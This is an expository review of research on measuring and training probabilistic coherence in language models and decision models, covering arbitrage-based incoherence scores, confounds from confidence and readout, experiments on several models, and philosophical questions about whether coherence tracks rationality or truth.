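When a full check takes too much computation, researchers can limit how many propositions they compare at once. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bettors who may trade on at most k propositions. The best guaranteed profit never falls as k grows, because a bettor allowed four propositions can still make any bet that needs only three. It also never exceeds the profit found by a full check. For a fixed k, the work is manageable, since a set of 100 propositions has 161,700 groups of three.

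A limited check therefore gives a lower bound on the agent's incoherence. In the three-valve example, a bettor restricted to two propositions earns nothing, while one allowed three earns 0.233. A score of 0 doesn't limit how large a conflict a wider check could find. Dragonevskiy also restricts the groups to instances of listed logical rules, such as negation or transitivity, so the check would miss the three-valve conflict unless someone had listed the relevant rule.

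He proposes calling a model's result its degree of "understanding" of a vocabulary. This seems too strong, because a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% would pass at every level.

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) gives a practical example of local coherence without global coherence. Joy tested Jev, a commercial product, and Laya, a small model that anyone can run. Both sort short texts, such as customer requests, and return a probability for every option. Joy asked each system to choose among broad categories, to choose directly among all the specific labels, and to choose a specific label assuming each broad category in turn was correct. Each system answered 36,000 questions on the same 2,500 texts.

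The probabilities in each answer summed to 1, apart from rounding, but the answers were inconsistent with one another. A broad category should have the same probability as its specific labels combined. Joy measured the gap by total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Across three datasets, Jev's average gap was between 0.219 and 0.349, while Laya's was between 0.424 and 0.689.

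These figures are also lower bounds, because two methods can agree on a category's total while disagreeing on the labels within it. For example, one method might give two labels 0.3 and 0.1 while the other gives them 0.1 and 0.3. A disagreement also does not show which answer to trust. On one dataset, working through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3.

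### Combining many checks

A score for the whole agent depends on which questions the researcher includes. Leaving out one of the three pairs of valves lowers the incoherence from 0.233 to 0, although the agent's beliefs are the same. If the researcher scores many groups of questions separately, the whole-agent score also depends on how the researcher combines the group scores.

Dragonevskiy's experiment illustrates this. He tested four small language models on 600 groups of related statements, and said in advance that he would abandon the project if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. All four medians were below 0.05, but a later breakdown showed different results. The negation columns show the median profits for pairs of a statement and its negation, in Russian yes-or-no questions and English true-or-false questions. The last column shows the average profit from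 betting on differences between a model's answers to the same statement in these two formats.

| Model | Median, main patterns | Negation, Russian | Negation, English | Between formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

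The largest possible profit on a negation pair is 0.5, so the smallest model was close to the maximum in Russian. The overall median did not show this because most of the groups were tests of paraphrase, conjunction or transitivity. An agent that answers "yes" to everything passes all of those tests and fails only on negation.

The subject also mattered. On negation and paraphrase tests, the 7B model had a median of 0 for capital cities, but 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for comparisons of river lengths. Dragonevskiy had planned the breakdown by subject in advance, but added the breakdown by question type after seeing the results, so the second is exploratory. Together, the two breakdowns are still a good reason to report more detailed scores alongside any overall figure.

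### Stock forecasts from 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar used events that divide the possible outcomes into few enough cases for a complete check. They sampled 100 stock-days, each a stock paired with a date between August and December 2025, and collected 365,100 answers from 15 language models. About 95% of the answers came from GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose as their main model partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent. It was also released before the sample period, so it could not have learned the outcomes in training.

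For each stock-day, Andrews and Sarkar gave the model 60 days of returns in units of their standard deviation, but not the company's name. The next day's return could be below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. They asked about each event in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers, and then solved their linear program using all 14 credences together.

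GPT-OSS-120B had an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. This means that the largest change needed in any one credence to make the credences coherent was about 0.2 percentage points on average. The average profit is small, but rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005. On 6 of the 100 stock-days, the profit was at least 0.01.

Other models scored much worse, with Mistral Small 3.2 averaging the highest at 0.199. That is nearly 100 times the lowest score, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models were usually also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the other 14 models may have seen the outcomes in training, which makes their accuracy harder to interpret. This doesn't invalidate their coherence scores, because a model that had memorised every outcome would be coherent.

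#### Richer logical links

Questions that linked two stocks increased incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked the usual 14 questions about each, as well as questions about the 16 combinations of ranges, such as both returns falling below −1. Including the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024. Questions linking several days had a similar effect.

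Adding questions to a set can never lower the score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about single ranges for one stock and four about combinations. In a "linked" set, the four combinations made up one of the single ranges, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. In a "dispersed" set, the combinations belonged to different ranges. The average profit was higher for linked sets, by about 0.001 for two stocks and about 0.002 in a similar comparison for two days.

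The comparison shows that the dispersed sets did not reveal conflicts that were already present, just as the separate pairs did not in the three-valve example. It does not show that the model reasons less well about linked events. A linked set has an extra equation to satisfy, so errors of the same size in each answer would produce a larger violation.

#### The wording and grouping of questions

Irrelevant remarks also changed the score, in some cases by a factor of ten. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven short notes from the person asking for the forecast. Most of the notes increased incoherence significantly, including one that mentioned having had coffee that morning. The largest increases came from a note that expressed optimism about the stock and one in which the person admitted to not being an expert but guessed that the probability was around 70%.

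Such a guess can cause incoherence if it pulls every answer in the same direction. Suppose a model would give 0.3 to an event and 0.7 to its complement. If the guess moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.7, the credences become 0.38 and 0.70. They now sum to 1.08, and a bettor can guarantee 0.04 per unit staked. (This is only a possible mechanism, which the experiment did not isolate.)

Relevant information did not always reduce incoherence either. It fell when the prompt included the share of past returns in each range, but rose when the prompt included the company's name, a news headline, or an instruction for the model to calculate those shares itself and adjust them by judgement.

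When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, incoherence fell almost to the level expected from rounding. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore produce coherent forecasts for these events when the questions share a prompt. It may have worked out one distribution and read off the answers, or it may have adjusted the numbers until they added up. The result is weak evidence about its separate answers, because it gave those in sessions that didn't include the full set of questions.

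Random variation does not explain why the separate answers are incoherent. Across five repetitions, 95% of the main model's answers were identical, and averaging the repetitions improved coherence only modestly. The model would have scored very highly on a measure of agreement between repeated answers, even though its separate answers were incoherent with one another.

These prompting experiments used one model and one subject. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the 15 models would rank in the same order under different prompts, so each score is best read as applying to a model with a particular way of prompting it.

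### Agents assembled from several model calls

Some AI agents split a task among several models, or several calls to one model, and combine the answers. Suppose one component has credence 0.9 that a valve is open and 0.1 that it is closed, while another has 0.4 and 0.6. Both are coherent, but if the agent takes its credence in "open" from the first and its credence in "closed" from the second, it ends up with 0.9 and 0.6, which sum to 1.5.

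*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures this effect with a "compositional residual". The calculation first replaces each component's answers with the nearest coherent ones, so that no component contradicts itself. It then combines these answers into the agent's credences and takes their Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes) from the nearest set that is coherent overall. The residual is about 0.35 for the valve. In one of Kotawala's examples, four specialists each estimated the chance that the largest American AI stock-market launch of 2026 would come from a particular sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but the estimates summed to 2.50, which gives a residual of 0.749.

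Kotawala proves that coherence within each component guarantees coherence across the whole agent only when no logical constraint connects the components beyond those they already satisfy separately. Averaging also avoids the problem if every component answers every question coherently. For example, averaging the two components above gives 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1. But this requires several times as many answers, and assembled agents usually divide the questions to avoid that extra work.

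The main experiment simulated such an agent with four mid-sized models. Kotawala collected groups of logically related forecasting questions and randomly assigned each question to one of the models, which produced 1,876 sets of credences. The residual was above zero in 94% of the sets that divided all the possibilities among several outcomes, 66% of those with a statement and its negation, 43% of those with an "or" and 33% of those with an "and".

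These percentages exaggerate the problem because they count residuals of any size. In the 1,770 sets that Kotawala used to study betting decisions, half of the residuals were 0.004 or less, and a quarter were above 0.154. The percentages were also misleading in a repetition with more capable models. For questions with several exclusive outcomes, the share of residuals above zero rose from 94% to 97.8%, but their average size fell from 0.118 to 0.072.

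Part of the residual comes from combining models that disagree. When Kotawala replaced the four different models with four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average residual remained, depending on the type of question. Runs of one model on the same questions differ only by chance, so this remainder is presumably random variation. Random variation doesn't explain the whole effect, because average residuals of 0.025 to 0.096 persisted at a temperature of 0, where models always choose their most probable next word.

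In a smaller test, another model decided which specialist should answer each question. The average residual was 0.113, compared with 0.231 for random assignment, but the residual was above zero in all 20 cases. Telling the specialists about the other outcomes, the required total and each other's estimates lowered the average residual from 0.519, when they saw only their own question, to 0.298. Because this changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the logical constraint itself contributed.

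A mathematical correction removes the residual. For the four sectors, it subtracts 0.375 from each estimate, as long as none falls below 0. The correction works because it receives the logical constraints. Kotawala acknowledges that this gives it an advantage over methods that must infer them from text, and that the residual cannot be computed until someone has written the constraints down. An agent that plans in free-form text may not provide them.

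### Attributing a violation

A low residual or arbitrage profit describes a set of numbers, which may not match what the model believes. Andrews and Sarkar treat coherence as a property of a model's responses, and Joy says that claims about internal beliefs would need further evidence. Incoherent numbers may come from incoherent beliefs or from a readout that distorted coherent ones.

Dragonevskiy found several distortions of the second kind. In one version of his experiment, a letter labeling an option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted some answers. In another, a model's reasoning format took up the position where he read the answer. His filter for unclear answers caught neither problem, and he noticed them only because the answers in different formats disagreed so badly.

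Laya has a less obvious readout effect because its software rescales the probabilities by an amount that depends on the number of options. With 6 to 10 options it leaves them almost unchanged, but with 11 or more it makes them more extreme, as halving a language model's sampling temperature does. One of Joy's datasets has 10 broad categories and 150 specific labels, so the answers to the broad and specific questions would probably disagree somewhat even if the model's unscaled probabilities agreed.

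#### Testing the readout separately

Matta and colleagues try to separate the two sources by testing the readout as well as the probabilities. They point out that a violation shows only that the beliefs are incoherent, the readout is unfaithful, or both. A faithful readout should give the same credence when the question or the answer is reworded without changing its meaning. If a readout passes both rewording tests and still produces incoherent credences, they attribute the incoherence to the model's beliefs.

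They applied this to a readout called SliCK, which samples 16 answers and uses the share that agree as the model's credence. To test coherence, they used two-step questions, such as "In which country was the composer of this opera born?" They compared the model's confidence in its answer to the full question with its confidence when they supplied the correct composer. Supplying the composer removes a step, so they argue that the model should then be at least as confident. It was less confident in 31% of cases.

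Matta and colleagues describe such violations as genuine failures of the model, but SliCK does not meet their condition for that conclusion. It treats reworded answers alike by design, but rewording the question changed its credences by 0.163 on average. Two other readouts, a probability stated in words and the probability of the word "True", were much more stable when the question was reworded, largely because they were almost always close to certainty. Both gave very different credences to answers with the same meaning. So none of the three readouts lets us confidently attribute the violations to the model's beliefs.

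Sampling error may also cause some of the violations. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to each of two questions with a stable probability of 0.8. With 16 samples per question, the share of preferred answers will be higher for the first question than for the second about 41% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues argue that their violations are not noise because differences between reworded questions grew when they took more samples. That is evidence about rewording, but it doesn't establish how many of the 31% would disappear with more samples.

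The logical requirement can also be wrong. Suppose a model is 95% sure that Rossi composed the opera and almost certain that Rossi was born in Italy, so its confidence in "Italy" as the composer's birthplace is about 0.94. If the composer was actually Weber, the researcher's second question is where Weber was born, and the model may be only 60% sure of its answer. Its confidence drops even though its beliefs are coherent and the readout is accurate. Because the model was wrong about the composer, the second question was not an easier version of the one it had answered. A researcher could exclude such cases by keeping only questions on which the model gets the first step right.

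#### When there may be no single belief to read

Passing or failing the rewording tests does not settle the matter if a model's credences really do change with the wording. Dragonevskiy shows how this could result from training a model to predict text. Suppose half of the training texts assert a claim and half deny it, and 80% of the texts in one style assert it while 80% of those in another style deny it. A perfect predictor would give the claim 0.8 in the first style and 0.2 in the second. A bettor who traded on both answers could guarantee 0.3 per unit staked. (Dragonevskiy's theorem gives 0.6, which is the profit on two whole tickets.)

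The predictor has made no mistake about the texts, since the style is good evidence about what the writer will say. It is incoherent only if we treat both numbers as its credence in the same claim. Neither more training on the same texts nor a more accurate readout would remove the difference between the numbers.

How much the source of a violation matters depends on how the score is used. If a program acts on a model's stated probabilities, violations can lead to inconsistent decisions whether the fault lies in the model's beliefs or in the readout, so it is enough to test the stated probabilities. Researchers who want to make claims about what the model believes also need a readout that has passed independent tests and a logical constraint that holds for the model's actual answers.

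## Separating coherence from confidence

A coherence score can partly reflect how extreme an agent's answers are, even when the readout is faithful and the logical constraint is correct. For a statement and its negation, we can use simple arithmetic to work out how large this effect can be and where it stops.

### How much room extreme answers leave

Suppose an agent gives a statement a credence of at least 1 − e and its negation a credence of at most e, where e is small. The two credences sum to between 1 − e and 1 + e, so their sum differs from 1 by at most e. If an agent always gives one of the two a credence of 0.95 or more and the other 0.05 or less, the sum is never off by more than 0.05, even if the agent picks numbers within those ranges at random. If both credences lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the sum can be off by as much as 0.2.

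This limit holds only when the two credences fall on opposite sides of 0.5. If both are at least 1 − e, they sum to at least 2 − 2e, so the gap is at least 1 − 2e. The gap has the same minimum if both are at most e. The contradictory agent from the valve example, with its gap of 0.8, is one such case.

Extreme answers therefore produce either a very small gap or a very large one. With e at 0.05, the gap is at most 0.05 or at least 0.9. As an agent's answers approach 0 and 1, its average gap approaches the share of pairs in which it accepts or rejects both statements. The median gap can then be almost 0 even if the agent flatly contradicts itself on 40% of pairs.

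Extreme credences affect scores on other probability laws differently. Matta and colleagues found that probabilities stated in words deviated from the product rule for chains of questions by 0.060 on average, compared with 0.257 for the share of 16 samples that agreed. The deviation was smaller for the stated probabilities because nearly all of them were close to certainty. But when the same model rated several rival answers to one question, the sum of its stated probabilities differed from 1 by 5.055 on average, because it rated many incompatible answers as almost certain.

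Indecision can also improve a score. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) tested 21 models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The benchmark covers 50 laws, such as the rule that merging two options should add their probabilities. The models scored between 56.5 and 83.9 out of 100. A program that ignored the question and gave every answer the same probability scored 89.4.

That program gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, never changes its answer when the wording changes, and never rates a conjunction above its parts. It fails 9 of the 17 laws about adding probabilities. For example, if two of four options are merged, the merged option should get 0.5, but the program gives each of the three remaining options a third. The overall score averages five categories, and the program scores 100 in the other four. Feng points out that making a model's probabilities more equal leaves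 its most probable answer unchanged, so its accuracy stays the same while its coherence score approaches 89.4.

Some laws are impossible to break unless the agent is confident. The probability that three statements are all true must be at least the sum of their probabilities minus 2. If each statement has a probability of 0.95, this minimum is 0.85, but if each has a probability of 0.6, the minimum is below 0 and any answer passes. In 84% of Feng's tests of this kind of law, the minimum was 0 or lower. Confidence can therefore raise or lower a coherence score, depending on which laws the score tests.

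### The Jev and Qwen3.8-27B comparison

In September 2026, Li and colleagues compared two systems and tried to rule out confidence as an explanation for the difference between them. One was Jev, TypeSafe's commercial decision model, which Joy also tested. TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026, and according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the model's architecture and training data are not public. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, a language model whose weights anyone can download.

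The study used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 items, the systems decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the other 60, they decided whether passages from a medical paper support a "yes" or a "no" to a research question, or leave the answer uncertain. For every label, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which gave 480 pairs of questions.

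Qwen's credences are measured in two ways. The first-token readout compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word, and the stated readout is the probability the model writes down when asked for one.

| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the sum and 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average of the sum minus 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
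| Pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| "Yes" to both questions | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| "No" to both questions | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions. The first-token readout gives too little total probability to a statement and its negation, and often rejects both. The stated readout gives them too much and more often accepts both. A claim that Qwen is too reluctant to say "yes" would therefore hold for only one readout, although both use the same model and items.

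The stated readout also shows the all-or-nothing pattern of extreme answers. About 70% of its answers were either 0.95 or 0.05, and a pair with one of each sums to exactly 1. Its sums missed 1 by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's did, but its average gap was almost twice as large. If all 57 pairs with both answers on the same side of 0.5 used these values, each would miss by 0.9, and together they would account for 0.107 of the 0.122 average gap.

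#### Matching on confidence

Li and colleagues tested whether Jev looked better only because its answers were more extreme. They kept only the pairs for which the two systems' credences in "the label is X" differed by at most 0.10. On these 253 pairs, the average gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first-token readout. The difference between the systems was 0.229, the same as in the full sample.

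Both averages fell, perhaps because two systems are more likely to agree closely when both give credences near 0 or 1. But the difference also remained among less extreme answers. On the 191 pairs for which both systems gave "the label is X" a credence between 0.1 and 0.9, the average gaps were 0.099 and 0.332.

The two systems were similarly confident. Jev's answers were 0.337 away from 0.5 on average, and Qwen's were 0.317 away. This difference in confidence could hardly explain a gap more than four times as large.

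#### The logit scale

Li and colleagues also measured violations in logits, which give more weight to differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.01 to 0.02 changes the logit by about 0.70, while moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it by only 0.04. A confident system's violations therefore no longer look small just because its probabilities are near 0 or 1. The average violation on this scale was 0.41 for Jev and 2.15 for Qwen's first-token readout.

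The logit of 0 is infinite, so researchers have to choose a limit. Li and colleagues treated anything below 0.01 as 0.01 and anything above 0.99 as 0.99. The choice of limits can strongly affect the result. Credences of 0.01 and 0.90 have a logit violation of about 2.40, but moving the limits to 0.05 and 0.95 reduces it to 0.75. After rounding, 18.1% of Qwen's answers were at one of the original limits, compared with 0.5% of Jev's. With the stricter limits, the difference between the systems shrank from 1.74 to 1.24. Matching is the better safeguard here because it doesn't need a limit.

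#### Repeat noise

Jev can return slightly different probabilities for the same request. This random variation alone makes the average gap positive, even in a system that is coherent on average, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when the gaps are measured as absolute values.

Li and colleagues therefore asked Jev every question twice. They measured how much the sum of the two credences changed between repeats and divided this by √2, because the difference between two independent readings varies √2 times as much as a single reading. The result, 0.013, estimates the gap that a coherent system with Jev's noise would show. Jev's actual gap was 0.064, about five times larger. Averaging its two sets of answers reduced the gap only to 0.063, whereas a gap caused only by noise would have fallen to about 0.045.

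Repeating a request does not test whether an answer depends on the wording. Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was one of the other two, which means the same as "not X". Jev's answers to the two wordings differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap, so some of its apparent incoherence may be sensitivity to wording.

*Latent Coherence* separates these sources by asking some questions in three wordings and estimating how much of the violation remains after allowing for differences between wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average violation, 0.26 on the logit scale. But the estimated violation that persisted across wordings was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's was not statistically distinguishable from 0. Averaging answers over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's violation much more than Gemini's.

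#### Double negation

Two of the six labels, "contradiction" and "negative", are already negative in meaning, so asking whether the label is "not contradiction" creates a double negative. A system might misread the question without having incoherent beliefs about the sentences. Li and colleagues removed these two labels, which left 320 pairs. On those pairs, Jev's average gap was 0.057 and Qwen's rose to 0.385. Misread double negatives cannot explain Qwen's result, because Qwen did best on the labels that were removed.

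### Where the two systems fail

Jev's violations shrink as it becomes more confident. Its average gap was 0.142 when its credence in "the label is X" was within 0.2 of 0.5, and 0.018 when that credence was at least 0.4 from 0.5. Credences near 0 and 1 leave less room for a gap, which explains part of the drop, but the gap also fell on the logit scale, from 0.64 to 0.24.

Qwen's first-token violations did not shrink in this way. From the least confident group to the most confident, the average gaps were 0.296, 0.333 and 0.272. This is possible because a confident answer about a statement doesn't guarantee an extreme answer about its negation. For the label "entailment", Qwen's average credence was a fairly confident 0.11 for the statement that the label applied, but only 0.42 for the statement that it did not.

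Jev has a systematic error that a simple measure of confidence would not reveal. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so coherent credences in the three labels must sum to 1. When Li and colleagues asked about each label separately, Jev's credences summed to 1.14 on average and exceeded 1 on 159 of 160 items. Asking all ten questions about an item in one request didn't help, though it did in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments with GPT-OSS-120B.

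Jev gave slightly too much credence to single labels and slightly too little to "one of the other two labels". These errors nearly cancelled in the average sum, which was off by only 0.004, but the average absolute gap was 0.054. A validation that relied on the average sum, or on only one kind of question, would have made Jev look better than it was.

Jev's most probable label matched the reference label on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen's first-token readout, so its better coherence did not come from giving empty answers. The comparison is good evidence about these two systems, but it doesn't establish that decision models are generally more coherent than language models. Qwen is only one language model, and Li and colleagues ran it with its reasoning mode off. They also cite another study in which GPT-5 gave almost perfectly complementary answers.

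### Low incoherence with high confidence

Dragonevskiy reached the same problem from a different direction, also in September 2026. His initial tests had found median arbitrage profits close to zero for two of four small language models. He later checked how confident the models had been, using a measure that he calls informativeness:

informativeness = 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

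The score is 0 for a credence of 0.5, about 0.53 for 0.9, about 0.92 for 0.99 and 1 for certainty. Despite its name, it measures only confidence. The formula doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so a model that is certain of a falsehood gets the maximum score.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had an informativeness of about 1 on almost every type of question and a median profit of 0.0001. The 3-billion version's informativeness was also near the maximum, while the 1.5-billion version's was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. The apparent improvement in coherence with size may therefore have been partly an increase in confidence.

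The 7-billion-parameter model's results fit the all-or-nothing pattern. Its overall median was low, but it typically contradicted itself about as badly as possible on mountain heights and river lengths.

SmolLM3-3B, from a different family of models, did not fit the pattern. Its informativeness was 0.34 to 0.48 higher for statements about the real world than for statements about invented people and places. This difference makes sense because a model has no facts for judging many invented claims. Dragonevskiy suspects that Qwen's near-certainty comes from how its developer trained that family, not from size alone. The SmolLM3-3B result makes this explanation plausible, but one model isn't enough to confirm it.

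### Training against a bettor

Dragonevskiy then trained models to be more coherent. In the first training experiment, he gave Qwen2.5-1.5B facts to learn and added a penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could make from pairs of its answers. For a statement and its negation, the penalty was half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two credences. For the same statement in two question formats, it was half the difference between the credences. A comparison group learned the facts without the penalty.

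A second experiment added a Brier-score term. The table shows averages over the training runs. "Chains" are questions that require combining comparisons, such as working out who is oldest.

| Training | Runs | Profit on negations (median) | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| First experiment, facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| First experiment, facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
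| Second experiment, facts only | 10 | 0.282 | 83% | 94% |
| Second experiment, facts, penalty and Brier term | 10 | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

The penalty nearly eliminated incoherence on negations in the first experiment, but accuracy differed greatly between runs, which the average does not show. One run was coherent and 97.5% accurate on chains, while two others did no better than chance. Dragonevskiy found two ways training could collapse. In one, every credence moved to 0.5. In the other, the model gave extreme credences that agreed with one another but were no longer related to the truth.

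Both outcomes are possible because the negation penalty is 0 for any credence p, as long as the negation gets 1 − p. A model gets the same penalty for credences of 0.95 and 0.05, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.05 and 0.95. The format penalty doesn't distinguish between these either, because any credence satisfies it if it is the same in every format. Training on facts was supposed to keep the credences close to the truth, but it was not enough in the collapsed runs.

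The Brier term penalizes both kinds of collapse, adding 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 and nearly 1 for a confident error. Dragonevskiy applied it only to statements with known truth values, so it did not penalize uncertainty about invented statements.

With the Brier term, eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one narrowly missed the required accuracy on chains. He also reduced the weight of the betting penalty from 1 to 0.3 and, during training, saved the version of the model that did best on a combination of accuracy and coherence. The lower weight wasn't essential, since four runs with the Brier term and the original weight also did well. But choosing the best saved version may have avoided some collapses, so the experiment doesn't isolate the Brier term's contribution to stability.

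A further experiment tested whether the Brier term alone produced the coherence. Training with the Brier term but no betting penalty lowered the median profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118. This is not surprising, because the Brier term pushed the probabilities of many statements towards their truth values and those of their negations towards the opposite values. Adding the betting penalty lowered the profit further, to 0.0015. The Brier term alone did not reduce differences between question formats, while adding the penalty reduced the average profit from 0.137 to 0.041. Training for accuracy therefore had different effects from training for coherence.

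The problem returned in one of four runs of the larger Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters. All four runs ended with a negation profit of about 0, but in that one the model answered only 51% of factual questions correctly. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided the collapse, which is encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that the adjustment is reliable.

A model's median profit can also be near zero while some large contradictions remain. When the experiment was repeated with Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another developer, the median profit on negations fell to 0 when rounded to four decimal places, and accuracy was higher than without the penalty. But the average profit was still 0.076, down from 0.221, so a minority of much larger contradictions must have remained.

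These experiments have a single author and have not been peer reviewed. Dragonevskiy calls them preregistered because he wrote his criteria in dated files before each run, but he kept the files himself instead of depositing them with an outside registry. Most of the models are small, the questions come from templates, and each version of the training had at most ten runs. The experiments are weak evidence about how often collapse occurs or how it changes with model size. They are much better evidence that collapse is possible, because one clear case is enough to show that a low incoherence score doesn't guarantee useful beliefs. The arithmetic is an independent reason to expect such cases.

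### How to validate a coherence score

None of these studies gives a complete procedure for checking whether a score measures coherence or confidence, so the one below extends the test from the valve example and adds the controls described above. It is meant for scores that measure departure from the probability axioms.

1. Plant a contradiction without changing confidence. Take a coherent set of answers and replace one credence p with 1 − p. For example, 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.8 and 0.8. Each answer is as far from 0.5 as before, but the gap between the sum and 1 has risen from 0 to 0.6, so the score should get worse. Researchers can edit recorded answers to do this, which tests the score without depending on how a particular model behaves. Answers of exactly 0.5 are unsuitable because the replacement leaves them the same.

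2. Change confidence without changing the logic. Start with a probability distribution over all the possible cases, make it more or less extreme, and recalculate every credence from it. The credences remain coherent, so the score should stay perfect. Average confidence fails this test, as do the overlap measure of mutual support and the two-term CCS loss.

3. Score artificial agents whose behaviour is known. Feng's program that gives every answer the same probability shows how high a score an agent can get without using the question. He also tested a program that gives unrelated random probabilities to different questions, which scored 34.5. These figures help readers judge whether a score of 80 is impressive.

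4. Compare real agents at similar levels of confidence. Researchers should also repeat and reword the questions to estimate noise, and check that unusual wording, such as double negatives, does not explain the difference.

5. Report confidence and accuracy beside the coherence score. The average violation should also appear with the median and with the share of pairs in which the agent accepts or rejects both a statement and its negation, since any one of these can hide a problem that the others reveal.

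A researcher who tries to change only an agent's confidence can make its credences incoherent by sharpening each one separately. Suppose an agent gives three exclusive labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Squaring these numbers and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which still sum to 1. But if the researcher treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, and squares and rescales the probabilities of yes and no for each, the probabilities of yes become 0.69, 0.16 and 0.01, which sum to about 0.86.

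The matching in the fourth step also shouldn't be too strict. If researchers kept only pairs for which both systems gave the same credence to the statement and the same credence to its negation, the two systems would have identical violations by definition. Li and colleagues avoided this by matching only the credence in the statement. Researchers could also match how far each credence is from 0.5, regardless of direction. Violations could then still differ, because an agent that answers 0.9 and 0.1 would count as equally confident as one that answers 0.9 and 0.9.

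*Latent Coherence* limits the problem earlier, by choosing questions for which the correct probabilities of the main event and its possible circumstances lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers were still at most 0.01 or at least 0.99, so the answers still need to be checked.

The final step matters because coherence and confidence together still don't show whether an agent knows anything. Suppose four agents each give credences in "open" and "closed" for 100 valves, half of which are open. The guessing agent gives 0.9 to one state at random and 0.1 to the other, and is right half the time. The informed agent uses the same numbers but is right about 90 valves. The score for correct answers is the share of yes-or-no questions that an agent gets right, with a credence of 0.5 counting as half right.

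| Agent | Average gap | Average confidence | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.41 |
| Informed | 0 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 |
| Contradictory | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.41 |

The undecided and guessing agents correspond to the two kinds of collapse in Dragonevskiy's training runs. Confidence distinguishes them from each other but can't distinguish the guessing agent from the informed one, whereas the share of correct answers and the Brier score can. The guessing and contradictory agents differ only in the average gap.

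## Whether a more coherent agent is more rational or closer to the truth

The guessing agent's credences were perfectly coherent but right about only half the valves, so coherence alone doesn't make an agent well informed. Philosophers who defend probabilism usually claim only that an incoherent agent is making a mistake it could recognise without inspecting any valves. They disagree about what the mistake is, whether a small departure from coherence is better than a large one, and whether coherence is ever evidence of truth.

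### Coherence and responding to evidence

Probabilism is one requirement of structural rationality, which concerns how an agent's beliefs, credences and intentions fit together. Substantive rationality concerns how well they respond to the agent's evidence and other reasons. Suppose an agent sees a reliable gauge indicate that a valve is closed, but keeps credence 0.9 in "open" and 0.1 in "closed". These credences are structurally rational because they sum to 1, but substantively irrational because the agent has disregarded the gauge.

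In *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), John Broome treats many structural requirements as applying to combinations of attitudes. Someone who believes she ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to violates such a requirement, and she could satisfy it by changing either the belief or the intention. Similarly, the probability axioms rule out credences of 0.9 in both "open" and "closed", but they don't determine which one to lower.

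In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny asked what reason anyone has to satisfy such requirements. The contradictory agent could become coherent by lowering its credence in "closed" to 0.1, even if all its evidence indicates that the valve is closed, and it is hard to see what it would gain. In *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), Kolodny suggests that when attitudes conflict, the agent's reasons already fail to support at least one of them. If the evidence supports 0.5 for each state of the valve, both credences of 0.9 are too high. An agent that corrected each credence to fit the evidence would become coherent as a by-product, so on this view incoherence is a sign that the agent has responded badly to its evidence.

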